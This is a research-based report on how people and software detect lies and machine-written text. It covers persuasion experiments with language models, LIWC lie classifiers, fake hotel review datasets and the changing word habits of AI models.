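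People may be better at recognising false claims than at recognising machine authorship. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true and whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. The participants could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users, but they scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets by people and only slightly lower, 0.89, at recognising false tweets by GPT-3.

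Conversation can persuade more than a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

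The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the participant added only about 0.4 points. This is consistent with the phishing results, because an email about someone's own research gives them a reason to click, while knowing a person's age and politics does not necessarily produce a better argument about taxation.

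Factual accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded readers. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

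All this took place in paid surveys, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Outside paid surveys, few people may be willing to argue with a chatbot about politics for that long.

### Which rules of thumb mislead readers

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments, with 4,600 participants, on why people do so badly at recognising machine writing. The texts were self-descriptions of the kind people write for dating sites, job applications and Airbnb host pages. Some came from real profiles, and the researchers trained language models to write the others.

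In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy was still only 51.6% when they were offered money for correct answers, and 51.2% when they were told after each answer whether they were right. No demographic group did better than the others.

However, the participants agreed with each other slightly more often than chance, which means they shared some rules of thumb. To find these rules, the researchers measured features of each text and had 1,300 other people mark texts that were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then compared the features that made readers suspect a machine with those that actually correlated with machine authorship.

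| Feature of the text | What readers inferred | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | Machine |
| Repetition | Machine | Machine |
| Grammatical mistakes | Machine | Human |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | Machine | Human |
| First-person pronouns | Human | Neither |
| Talk about family | Human | Neither |

Two of the readers' rules, checking for nonsense and checking for repetition, worked. A simple classifier that used only those two was right 58.8% of the time, but the readers' other rules cancelled out that advantage. The signs in the table come from models from 2022 or earlier, so the table is not a reliable guide to current text. The readers' mistakes may last longer than these signs, because the mistakes come from ideas about what sounds human.

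Because readers share these rules, software can predict and exploit their verdicts. The researchers trained programs on the participants' answers and used them to select machine-written profiles that people were likely to take for human. In three further experiments, readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with only 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. The software achieved this by picking the texts that best matched what readers expected of a person, without any improvement in the models' writing.

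### Why some readers do much better

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found some readers who are very good at recognizing machine-generated text. They collected 150 English non-fiction articles from American publications and had language models write 150 more with the same headlines. Readers labelled the articles in batches of 60 and wrote a paragraph explaining each decision.

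On the first batch, four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 56.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used the models for editing, copywriting or similar work caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. Nobody had trained them for the task or told them which answers were right.

The five experienced readers then judged all 300 articles, including some that the researchers had reworked to avoid detection. By majority vote, they missed one machine-generated article and flagged no human-written ones. Of the automatic detectors in the study, only Pangram was nearly as accurate.

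Russell and colleagues' study differed in several ways from the experiments in which people failed. Its articles were much longer than a typical product review, so readers had more text to judge. It used ordinary commercial models, whereas Jakesch and colleagues had trained theirs on the kind of text being imitated. Readers also had to explain their judgments, which forced them to slow down. But the study's inexperienced readers had the same articles and the same task and still did little better than chance. Practice with machine writing is therefore the most likely reason for the gap.

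The readers' explanations support this. Inexperienced readers took any elaborate word or neutral tone as a sign of machine writing, while experienced readers knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused. This kind of practice differs from the general familiarity that made no difference in the review experiment, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes does not necessarily learn how it writes essays.

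The study tested only five experienced readers, too few to show how common this skill is. The researchers began with one person who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, but many other regular users might not. The main experiments also left out reviews, emails and chat messages, which give even a skilled reader much less text to examine.

### What an organisation can expect

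| Readers | Texts | Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 members of the public | Product reviews | 36% | 34% |
| Four inexperienced readers | Articles | 57% | about 52% |
| Five experienced readers, judging alone | Articles | 59% to 97%, depending on the reader | 1% to 12% |
| The same five, by majority vote | Articles | 99% | 0% |

An organisation should not rely on untrained staff or customers to notice machine writing, and asking more people will barely help. If each reader is right 50.8% of the time, as in the review experiment, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five readers would be right about 51.5% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 56%. A vote may add even less if readers share the same misleading rules, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

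Experienced readers are useful for checking longer texts, but an organisation should test them first. One of the five readers in Russell and colleagues' study caught at least 87% of the machine articles in each of the first three batches. When the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro, a newer model, the same reader caught 17%, and then none when they also instructed the model to sound more human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Another reader wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. The study used models from 2024, so a test today should use text from current ones.

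Voting helps experienced readers because they usually notice different things. If five readers each miss 7.3% of machine texts independently, at least three will miss the same text only about 0.35% of the time. In the study, the vote still caught 97% of the o1-pro articles even though one reader missed most of them. The vote made no errors on the 150 human articles, but the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 2%.

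A panel of five readers also costs at least $10 per article, since each reader earned $2. That is reasonable for a disputed op-ed but impractical for thousands of hotel reviews.

To avoid fraud, staff are often better off checking a message's sender and request than trying to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. In the German trial, generic phishing emails were about equally effective whether a person or a model wrote them, and the most effective emails came from a person. Staff who learn to look only for machine-like wording would have no defence against those.

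## Looking for signs of lying

Lie classifiers look for signs that lying may leave in a text. These signs may appear even in a fraudulent email that a person wrote, which contains no machine wording. Nearly all the research behind these classifiers concerns lies that people told, often in hotel and product reviews.

### Why lies might read differently

Psychologists have several theories about why a liar's wording might differ from an honest person's, and Velutharambath and colleagues review the main ones. Inventing a story and keeping it consistent takes mental effort, so liars may write shorter, simpler sentences and use more basic verbs of movement, such as "walk" and "go". They may also use fewer words such as "but", "except" and "without", because separating what happened from what did not takes extra thought.

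Liars may also want to distance themselves from the lie. Someone who never stayed at a hotel might write "the room was lovely" instead of "I loved my room", and so use "I" and "my" less often.

Memories of real events usually contain sights, sounds, places and times. Someone inventing an event has no such memory to draw on, so a false account may include less of this detail. Liars also have a reason to leave out anything a reader could check. In a fake review, for example, praising the service is safer than naming the waiter or mentioning the tram stop outside.

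The evidence only partly supports these theories. *Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 studies that used software to measure 79 cues. On average, liars showed more signs of mental effort, expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more and used fewer sensory words. But Hauch and colleagues call the overall effect small, and individual studies can have opposite results. In the 242 text conversations behind *On lying and being lied to* (2008), liars referred to themselves less, as expected, but wrote more and used more sensory words. The theories are also about human minds, so they give no reason to expect the same cues when a language model generates a false account of a hotel stay.

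### How software scores a text

In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues tested some of these ideas with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that looks up each word of a text in a dictionary. Their version had more than 2,000 words in 72 categories, such as first-person pronouns and motion verbs. The program calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category.

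Here are two invented reviews of 25 words each:

> Review A: I liked my room, but the bathroom was small. I slept well except on Saturday, when a wedding party kept me awake until after midnight.

> Review B: We loved this hotel! We walked to the shops, went to the spa and enjoyed a perfect dinner. Everyone should go there for their anniversary.

Review A has four first-person singular words ("I" twice, "my" and "me"), which is 16% of the text. Review B has none, but it has three motion verbs ("walked", "went" and "go"), or 12%.

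How often people use words from a category depends on the topic and on whether they are speaking, typing or writing by hand. To compare statements from different experiments, Newman and colleagues converted each percentage to a z score, which is how many standard deviations a text is above or below the average for its experiment. A standard deviation measures how much texts usually vary. They then multiplied each z score by a weight and added the results. A positive weight means that the category was more common in truthful statements. The weights below are theirs, but the averages and standard deviations are invented for the example.

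| Cue | A | B | Average | Standard deviation | z score, A | z score, B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | 16% | 0% | 6% | 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.260 |
| Third-person pronouns | 0% | 4% | 2% | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Negative emotion | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.217 |
| "But", "except", "without" | 8% | 0% | 4% | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.419 |
| Motion verbs | 0% | 12% | 4% | 4 | −1 | 2 | −0.259 |

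For review A, the sum is

(2.5 × 0.260) + (−1 × 0.250) + (−1 × −0.217) + (2 × 0.419) + (−1 × −0.259) = 1.71

The same calculation gives −1.28 for review B. With a cut-off of zero, A counts as truthful and B as deceptive, although nobody stayed at either hotel. In texts this short, a single word can change the score a lot. Changing "but" to "and" in review A would roughly halve its score, to 0.88.

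Newman and colleagues collected 568 statements from students in five experiments. In three, the students gave their true and false opinions on abortion. In another, they described people they liked and disliked, and in the remaining one, they denied stealing a dollar that some of them had taken. The researchers built an equation from each set of four experiments and tested it on the fifth. The equations correctly classified statements as true or false 59%, 59% and 67% of the time in the abortion experiments, 53% in the experiment on liked and disliked people, and 48% in the theft experiment.

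The paper's headline accuracy is 61% overall and 67% on the abortion statements. Those figures come from an equation fitted to the same statements it classified. Accuracy in the separate tests averages about 58%, which is a fairer estimate. Human judges were right 52% of the time on the abortion statements. In the theft experiment, liars used "I" slightly more than honest students did, the opposite of what the distancing theory predicts.

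### Why "Chicago" was a sign of lying

For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues took 400 five-star Tripadvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and paid 400 online workers a dollar each to write a fake one. Each worker saw a hotel's name and website and had to imagine working in its marketing department.

A classifier that used only LIWC categories labelled 76.8% of the reviews correctly. Adding counts of individual words and pairs of neighbouring words raised this to 89.8%. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right between 53% and 62% of the time.

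Some of the classifier's cues fitted the theories. Genuine reviews contained more words about physical space, such as "small", "bathroom" and "floor". Contrary to the theories, however, the fake reviews used "I" and "my" more often and contained more positive emotion. Ott and colleagues suggest that the workers stressed their own presence to sound credible. The positive tone is unsurprising, since their task was to praise the hotel. A cue that suggests lying in one setting can therefore suggest honesty in another, depending on what the liar is trying to achieve.

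"Chicago" counted more heavily towards "deceptive" than any other word. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) suggest this is because fake reviewers tend to give a hotel's full name and city. Genuine guests more often mention streets, prices and specific room features.

The team trained a word-counting classifier on an enlarged set of 1,600 Chicago hotel reviews, then tested it on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged reviews that were fake, fell from 0.88 to 0.70. City names were strong signs of a fake in the new reviews too, but a classifier that has learned to link "Chicago" with fakes does not apply that link to "Houston".

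Qu and colleagues then had language models suggest habits that might explain the predictive words, and scored every review for nine of them. Adding these scores raised accuracy in the other cities from 74.0% to 77.9%. The scores alone gave 71.7%, below the 74.0% reached without them.

Even the habit of naming the city may come more from how the dataset was made than from lying. Paid workers wrote the fakes in both collections, and someone who has seen only a hotel's name and website has little else to write about. In *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022) measured how much such differences matter. They had phone owners write honest and fake reviews of their own phones, had other people write fake reviews of phones they did not own, and collected matching reviews from Amazon.

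| What differed between the honest and fake reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether they were honest | 60% to 70% |
| Honesty, and whether the writer owned the phone | 66% to 74% |
| Honesty, and where the reviews came from | 84% to 87% |
| All three | about 88% |

The last row matches the design of the Chicago collection, and the accuracy is almost the same. Much of the 89.8% accuracy probably came from differences between Tripadvisor users and paid workers rather than from lying.

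Soldner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a classifier could tell honest reviews from reviews of products the writers did not know, though not very well. It could not tell honest reviews from lies about products the writers knew. This suggests that such classifiers may detect a lack of experience more than a wish to deceive, which would make it hard to catch a guest who stayed at a hotel and lied about the breakfast.

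### A ceiling of 70% to 75%

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports from 25 years of research on human lies. It combines the results of 3,653 classifiers from 161 of them. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval: 71.2% to 77.4%) on collections with equal numbers of truthful and deceptive texts.

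That is a large improvement on any single cue. Researchers measure the strength of a cue by *g*, the difference between the averages for truthful and deceptive texts, in standard deviations. Suppose the two groups form bell curves of the same width. The best cut-off is halfway between the averages, at a distance of *g*/2 from each. The share of texts on the correct side is then

*accuracy* = Φ(*g*/2)

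where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its average. The earlier analysis by Hauch and colleagues gives *g* = 0.26, so accuracy is Φ(0.13) = 0.552, or about 55%. To reach 74.4%, a classifier has to combine cues into a score with a *g* of about 1.31, five times as large.

Other approaches reach accuracy in the same range. Loconte and colleagues cite accuracy of about 70% when people code statements by hand for signs of real memory, and 71% for interviews designed to make lying harder. They infer from this agreement that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

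Calling this average a "ceiling" overstates it, because many individual classifiers score higher, and almost all the variation in the results reflects real differences between datasets and reports, not chance. However, some of the highest scores come from collections with the flaws that Soldner and colleagues exposed, and a quarter of the 289 reports used the Chicago reviews or their later extension. Unrelated methods also reach similar accuracy, so wording probably contains only limited information about whether someone is lying.

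Larger models have not made lie detection much more accurate. Language models such as BERT, which researchers can train further on examples of lies, were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical classifiers. Large language models were 1.2 points less accurate, perhaps because researchers mostly gave them instructions without training them for the task. The 1.2-point figure comes from only 12 reports, and the search covered work published up to the end of 2025, so it leaves out the newest models.

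### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar texts

A classifier learns from texts that someone has labelled truthful or deceptive, and those labels are often uncertain. Only 36 of the 289 reports relied entirely on statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. Another 110 relied on instructions to lie or tell the truth, without checking what participants wrote.

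After adjusting for other differences, Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy was 5.7 points higher with unchecked instructions to lie or tell the truth than with verifiable statements. They suggest that such instructions may produce unusually clear differences between truths and lies. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower when researchers inferred lies from evidence such as court decisions, probably because some of the labels were wrong.

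For still weaker labels, such as a reader's impression that a text was false, the analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing. This figure should not be taken literally, because almost all the texts with these labels came from the same kind of online source, and the analysis could not separate the effect of the labels from that of the source.

Classifiers were 4.7 points less accurate on average when tested on a different dataset, but researchers had run this test on only 24% of the 6,136 classifiers in the full review. Some classifiers failed completely. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers that could recognise false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about people's intentions.

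Velutharambath and colleagues found a similar failure. They asked people in Germany and English-speaking participants to argue for a statement and say whether they believed it. The usual cues were almost unrelated to whether the writers believed their arguments, and several kinds of classifier performed near chance. This is less surprising than it sounds, because people can argue for a claim they don't believe without inventing a memory.

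### Language models as judges of human lies

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, took on various personas and judged whether speakers were lying. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends, which it tended to judge as true. In interrogations about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of the people to be lying.

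*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a Michigan State University article about the research, reports that the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths in one study. Its accuracy would be about 53% if lies and truths were equally common. In another test, with a realistic proportion of liars, its accuracy was 15.9% on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. These results are a weak guide to detecting lies in written reviews because the model judged audio and video recordings.

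Qu and colleagues tested newer models on written text, giving them the 1,600 Chicago reviews without examples or hints.

| Model | Accuracy | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 36% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 55.1% | 19% |

All four models beat the 50% that guessing would give, although the paper describes their performance as no better than guessing. Their main weakness was accepting too many fakes. A list of the nine habits raised accuracy to between 60% and 70%, still well below that of the simple classifier trained on the same kind of review.

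Velutharambath and colleagues also found that language models, including larger ones, labelled most texts truthful. Asking the models to reason step by step biased them towards "deceptive" instead. Because a model's answers depend so much on the instructions, it needs testing with the exact instructions and type of text that an investigator plans to use.

### What one verdict is worth

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 74.4% of both honest and deceptive reviews. It will flag 744 of every 1,000 deceptive reviews and 256 of every 1,000 honest ones, so a deceptive review is about 2.9 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. If accuracy drops by 4.7 percentage points on unfamiliar reviews, the ratio falls to about 2.3. A flag is therefore only weak evidence of deceit, especially where fakes are rare.

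A platform should not remove a review or accuse its writer because of such a flag alone. A "truthful" verdict does not prove that a review is honest either, since about a quarter of deceptive reviews would receive it. The classifier's verdicts are more useful for deciding which reviews to investigate first, provided the platform has tested the classifier on similar reviews that it knows to be truthful or deceptive.

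Having a person make the final decision does not necessarily help. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which people made an accurate classifier's results worse, and others in which people relied too much on a classifier's advice. An investigator who overrules a verdict should therefore have outside evidence, such as a booking record, and not just a different impression of the wording.

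## Looking for signs of machine writing

Lie classifiers look for traces of a person's effort to deceive. A model makes no such effort when it generates a hotel review, but its wording still differs from human writing, and software can measure the difference by counting features of the text.

Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine language models wrote on the same topics. Druck works for Graphite, a digital marketing agency. For every word, short phrase and sentence pattern, the team compared two rates:

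*rate ratio* = uses per million words of machine text ÷ uses per million words of human text

Franzen (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Graphite counts a feature as a "tell" when it is at least twice as frequent in machine text as in human text and common enough to measure reliably. A phrase that appears 60 times per million words of machine text and 20 times per million words of human text has a ratio of 3, which meets the frequency threshold. The nine models had nearly 13,000 tells between them.

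A single telltale phrase is weak evidence. Suppose one review in ten is machine-written, so the odds are 1 to 9. Finding a rare phrase that is three times as common in machine-written text as in human text raises the odds to about 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. A second such phrase will usually raise the odds by less, because these phrases tend to occur together. The calculation also assumes that the ratio holds for reviews, but Graphite's counts come from web articles.

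### Words and phrases

Models from different developers produce different tells. Druck found that 65% of the tells were unique to one family of models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used superlatives such as "single most", and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used formal links such as "furthermore". The pattern "less like a ... and more like" was about 105 times as common in Opus 5's articles as in human ones.

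One of the best-known habits of machine writing is denying one description to offer a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) gives this example and the figure's classical name, epanorthosis. Druck counted corrective phrasing in general at 12 times the human rate in Astra's articles. But Dolan describes research in which models overused epanorthosis in some genres and underused it in others, so a count from web articles may not hold for reviews or speeches.

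The linguist Karolina Rudnicka says in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that models also avoid slang and contractions such as "gonna". She found that ChatGPT and Gemini differed about as distinctly as two human authors do. When writing about diabetes, for example, ChatGPT tended to use "glucose" and Gemini "blood sugar".

Language models overuse particular words, even though they are trained on human writing. Tom Juzek, a linguist, and Zina Ward, both of Florida State University, suspect that this comes from a later stage of training, in which people choose the better of two answers and developers adjust the model towards their choices. If those people slightly prefer answers with words like "intricate", training can make the model overuse those words. To test this, Juzek and Ward recruited English speakers from the Global South,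 where developers often hire people for this work. The recruits preferred texts containing the overused words. This result makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of any commercial model's vocabulary arose this way.

### Nouns and sentence structure

Machine prose often packs its meaning into nouns. The word-counting program LIWC measures something close to this with its score for "analytic" style. The score rises with articles and prepositions, which usually accompany nouns, and falls with pronouns, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, adverbs and negations. Here are two ways to make the same point about a hotel:

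> The proximity of the hotel to the station was an advantage.

> We liked it because we could walk to the station.

The first sentence has four articles and two prepositions, against one auxiliary verb, for a balance of +5. The second has one article and one preposition, against three pronouns, a conjunction and an auxiliary verb, for a balance of −3. (LIWC works with percentages of all words and rescales the result.)

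*Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) found that ChatGPT's hotel reviews were more analytic, more emotional, more descriptive and harder to read than human reviews.

Human and machine writing can differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025), in *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, analysed 467,985 texts by people and 11 models, covering eight kinds of writing from recipes to news. They measured, among other things, how many layers of clauses and phrases a sentence contains and how far apart its grammatically linked words are. "The breakfast was good" scores low on both. "The breakfast that the guests who arrived late had missed was good" scores higher because its nested clauses put eight words between "breakfast" and "was". Human sentences were simpler in all eight kinds of writing.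 The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the finding is a poor guide to current models.

### Sameness and missing detail

Zanotto and Aroyehun also found that human texts varied more than machine-generated ones. This difference appears across a collection and may not be visible in a single text. For example, 400 reviews that are all close to average in length, tone and complexity are suspicious, even though any one of them would be unremarkable.

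*I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) found the same uniformity in hotel reviews, using software that estimates a writer's traits, such as age and extraversion, from word choice. On most traits, the estimates varied less across ChatGPT's reviews than across human reviews. The software's age estimates for ChatGPT's reviews averaged 35, which is believable, but its estimates for human reviews covered a wider range.

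The title of their paper quotes a generated review in which the guest finds the room spacious and clean and sleeps like a baby every night. None of these details is specific to one hotel. In the Reuters Institute article, Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, describes machine prose as "a lot of words that don't say anything".

His remark is an editor's impression rather than a count, and missing detail is one of the easier signs of machine writing to remove. A guest can give the model her notes, and a fraudster can ask it to invent details such as a waiter or a broken lift. People also write vague reviews themselves. A lack of detail therefore justifies little more than asking the reviewer a question, such as which floor the room was on.

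### Which marks have faded

The em dash (the long dash that can replace a comma or brackets) was for a time the most popular sign of machine writing, and it had some basis. An article from McGill University cites a measurement in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, used em dashes 3.28 times as often as people did in standard essays. Instructions to avoid them had almost no effect.

Newer models have largely lost it. Graphite's counts, which Franzen updates with Claude Opus 5.5, also show what has happened to less famous habits:

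| Mark | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes, OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 3.28 times the human rate | GPT-6 Astra: 88% below the human rate |
| Em dashes, Claude | Opus 5: 2.92 per 1,000 words, similar to people | Opus 5.5: 0.015 per 1,000 words |
| Ornate or "mannered" prose, Claude (people score 6.65) | Opus 5: 16.75 | Opus 5.5: 10.57 |
| Number of tells, Claude | Opus 4: 3,746 | Opus 5.5: 2,548 |
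| Overall difference from human word use, Claude | Opus 5: 0.064 | Opus 5.5: 0.052 |
| Overall difference from human word use, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.101 | GPT-6 Astra: 0.109 |

The two em-dash figures for OpenAI come from different kinds of text, so only the direction of the change is reliable. The scores for ornate prose are also approximate because Claude Opus 5 assigned them.

An em dash was once taken as a sign of machine writing, but it now suggests that a text was written by a person rather than by Opus 5.5. The model uses about one every 67,000 words, while the people in Graphite's sample used roughly three per 1,000 words. If dashes fell at random, about 95% of human articles of 1,000 words would contain at least one, compared with 1.5% of articles by Opus 5.5. The true human share is lower because some writers use dashes much more than others, but it would still be higher than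 the model's.

The best-known signs of machine writing have faded faster than the rest. Graphite tracked 11 of them, including formulaic endings and words such as "delve" and "landscape". Their average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family, and Astra uses them 29% less often than people do. But Astra has about 3,700 tells of all kinds, slightly more than its predecessor, so machine prose has not become steadily more human, even though it is now harder to recognise from the well-known signs.

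### Why a list of telltale words ages quickly

A list of suspicious words describes the habits of particular models at a particular time. Only 45% of the tells Druck found in Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were common to both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. A list made from Sol's articles would miss much of what distinguishes Astra's, even though the same company released both models within months of each other.

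Publicity speeds this up. Druck suspects that developers deliberately remove signs that have become notorious, though Graphite's counts cannot confirm it. The people who rate answers may also contribute. Juzek and Ward's recruits liked most of the overused words but tended not to prefer texts containing "delve" or "nuanced", perhaps because many people had come to associate those words with ChatGPT. New words then replace the old ones. By September 2026, *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) was listing "load-bearing", "genuinely" and "smoking gun". Later that month, Graphite found that "is genuinely" was 26 times as common in Opus 5's articles as in those of its successor, so part of that list was already out of date.

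People's own language is changing too. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that "delve", "meticulous" and other words that ChatGPT overuses became more common in conversational podcasts after its release. Podcast guests mostly speak without a script, so this probably reflects a change in how people talk, although Juzek, quoted by the Reuters Institute, warns that the cause is hard to prove.

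For *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, Pew Research Center counted how often 27 words and phrases typical of AI appeared in 490,000 English-language web pages published since ChatGPT's release. The list includes "delve" and "tapestry", but also ordinary words such as "key", "significant" and "essential".

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-typical vocabulary | 11.9 | 26.0 |
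| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| "Not X, but Y" and similar patterns | 0.9 | 2.4 |

A typical page of 1,000 words now contains two or three words from the vocabulary list, so finding a couple of them in a review is no longer unusual. Some of the rise must come from machine-written pages and some may come from people, but the counts are not enough to tell how much comes from each.

The web pages from early 2023 in Pew's data contained about 0.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the human articles in Graphite's sample contained roughly five times as many. A rate that looks mechanical on an average web page can therefore be normal in an edited article. Anyone using such counts should make fresh ones, from current models and from human writing of the same kind as the disputed text.

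### Honest people, lying people and machines

The lie classifiers in the previous section might catch both human lies and machine-generated false reviews if the two were similar. Several studies have compared them directly.

Markowitz and colleagues had ChatGPT write hotel reviews and compared them with the honest and paid fake reviews in the Chicago collection, 1,200 reviews in all. They also compared human and machine versions of 900 news headlines. Software distinguished machine text from human text with 66% to 86% accuracy, depending on the comparison.

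Giorgi and colleagues used the same 400 honest and 400 fake reviews written by people, and collected 400 new ones from ChatGPT. Their software estimated 13 traits for each review: age, gender, empathy, five dimensions of personality and five broader patterns of word use. A classifier then used only these estimates to distinguish the groups.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Honest people and lying people | 0.678 |
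| Lying people and ChatGPT | 0.925 |
| Honest people and ChatGPT | 0.966 |

The trait estimates are rough. The empathy scores, for example, correlated at only 0.26 with people's questionnaire answers. It is safer to treat all 13 traits as summaries of vocabulary than as facts about the writer's personality, especially when the writer is a model.

Honest and lying people wrote much more like each other than like ChatGPT. The researchers report that ChatGPT was closer to the liars than to the honest guests on 11 of the 13 traits, but their tables support only nine, several by tiny margins, so any resemblance between machine text and human lies is slight. In a small test, GPT-4's reviews did not differ significantly from human ones in estimated age or gender, an early sign that the gap could shrink. However, those reviews averaged only 63 words, which gave the software little text to analyze.

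Trinh, Zarin and Rezapour (2025), in *Master of Deceit*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o produce truthful and deceptive texts modelled on a set of reviews and a set of transcribed interviews. The models' deceptive texts were wordier and more formal than the human ones and used more sophisticated vocabulary. The human ones referred more to other people and sounded more conversational, partly because the people in the interviews were speaking while the models were writing.

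*Human vs. Machine Deception* (Jaeger, Ibeneye and colleagues, April 2026) compared 500 articles that fact-checkers had found false or misleading with ChatGPT's rewrite of each one, which kept the false claims but changed the wording. Simple classifiers identified the author as human or machine with 93% to 96% accuracy on 200 articles held back for testing. Words for fear, trust and other emotions barely helped to tell the two apart, with an AUROC near 0.5, which is no better than chance.

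The best single cue was the Coleman-Liau index, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

*grade* = 0.0588 × *letters per 100 words* − 0.296 × *sentences per 100 words* − 15.8

A text with 450 letters and six sentences per 100 words has a grade of about 8.9. Adding half a letter per word raises the grade to 11.8. This index alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.952, and the machine versions were easier to read.

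Markowitz and colleagues had found that machine-written hotel reviews were more complex than human ones, the opposite of what Jaeger and colleagues found for political articles. Differences between the human texts probably explain much of this. Guests write about hotels in plain, short words, whereas political articles are often dense, so a model with a middling style would look complicated beside the reviews and simple beside the articles. Jaeger and colleagues also used only one model and one set of instructions, and asking for a rewrite may itself produce simpler text.

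The next table sets machine text beside what the previous section reported about human lies.

| Cue | Human lies, compared with honest writing | Machine text, compared with human writing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion in hotel reviews | More | More | Same |
| Estimated empathy in hotel reviews | Probably higher | Higher | Same |
| Negative emotion | More, on average | Less, in ChatGPT's writing | Opposite |
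| Description | Fewer sensory words, on average | More adjectives in hotel reviews | Opposite |
| Complexity | More signs of mental effort, such as simpler wording | Harder to read in hotel reviews, easier in rewritten fake news | Depends on the genre |
| First-person pronouns | Fewer on average, more in paid hotel reviews | No reliable difference in online profiles from 2022 or earlier | No match |
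| Variety between texts | About the same | Less | Machine text only |

The two cues that point the same way in human lies and machine text both come from hotel reviews in which paid writers and ChatGPT were told to praise the hotel, so they may reflect the assignment rather than lying. Other cues point in opposite directions, so a lie classifier trained on human writing could score a fabricated machine review as honest because it is cheerful and full of adjectives.

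### Does machine-like wording mean a text is false?

Giorgi and colleagues describe their classifier as separating truthful from deceptive language with an AUROC of up to 0.966. Every machine-written review in the study was false by design, since no model has stayed at a hotel, and every honest review came from a person. The classifier could therefore identify a review as false just by recognising it as machine-written, so the result doesn't show that a platform can find false reviews in general by looking for machine-like ones. When the task was to separate honest from deceptive reviews written by people, where authorship gave no help, the AUROC fell to 0.678.

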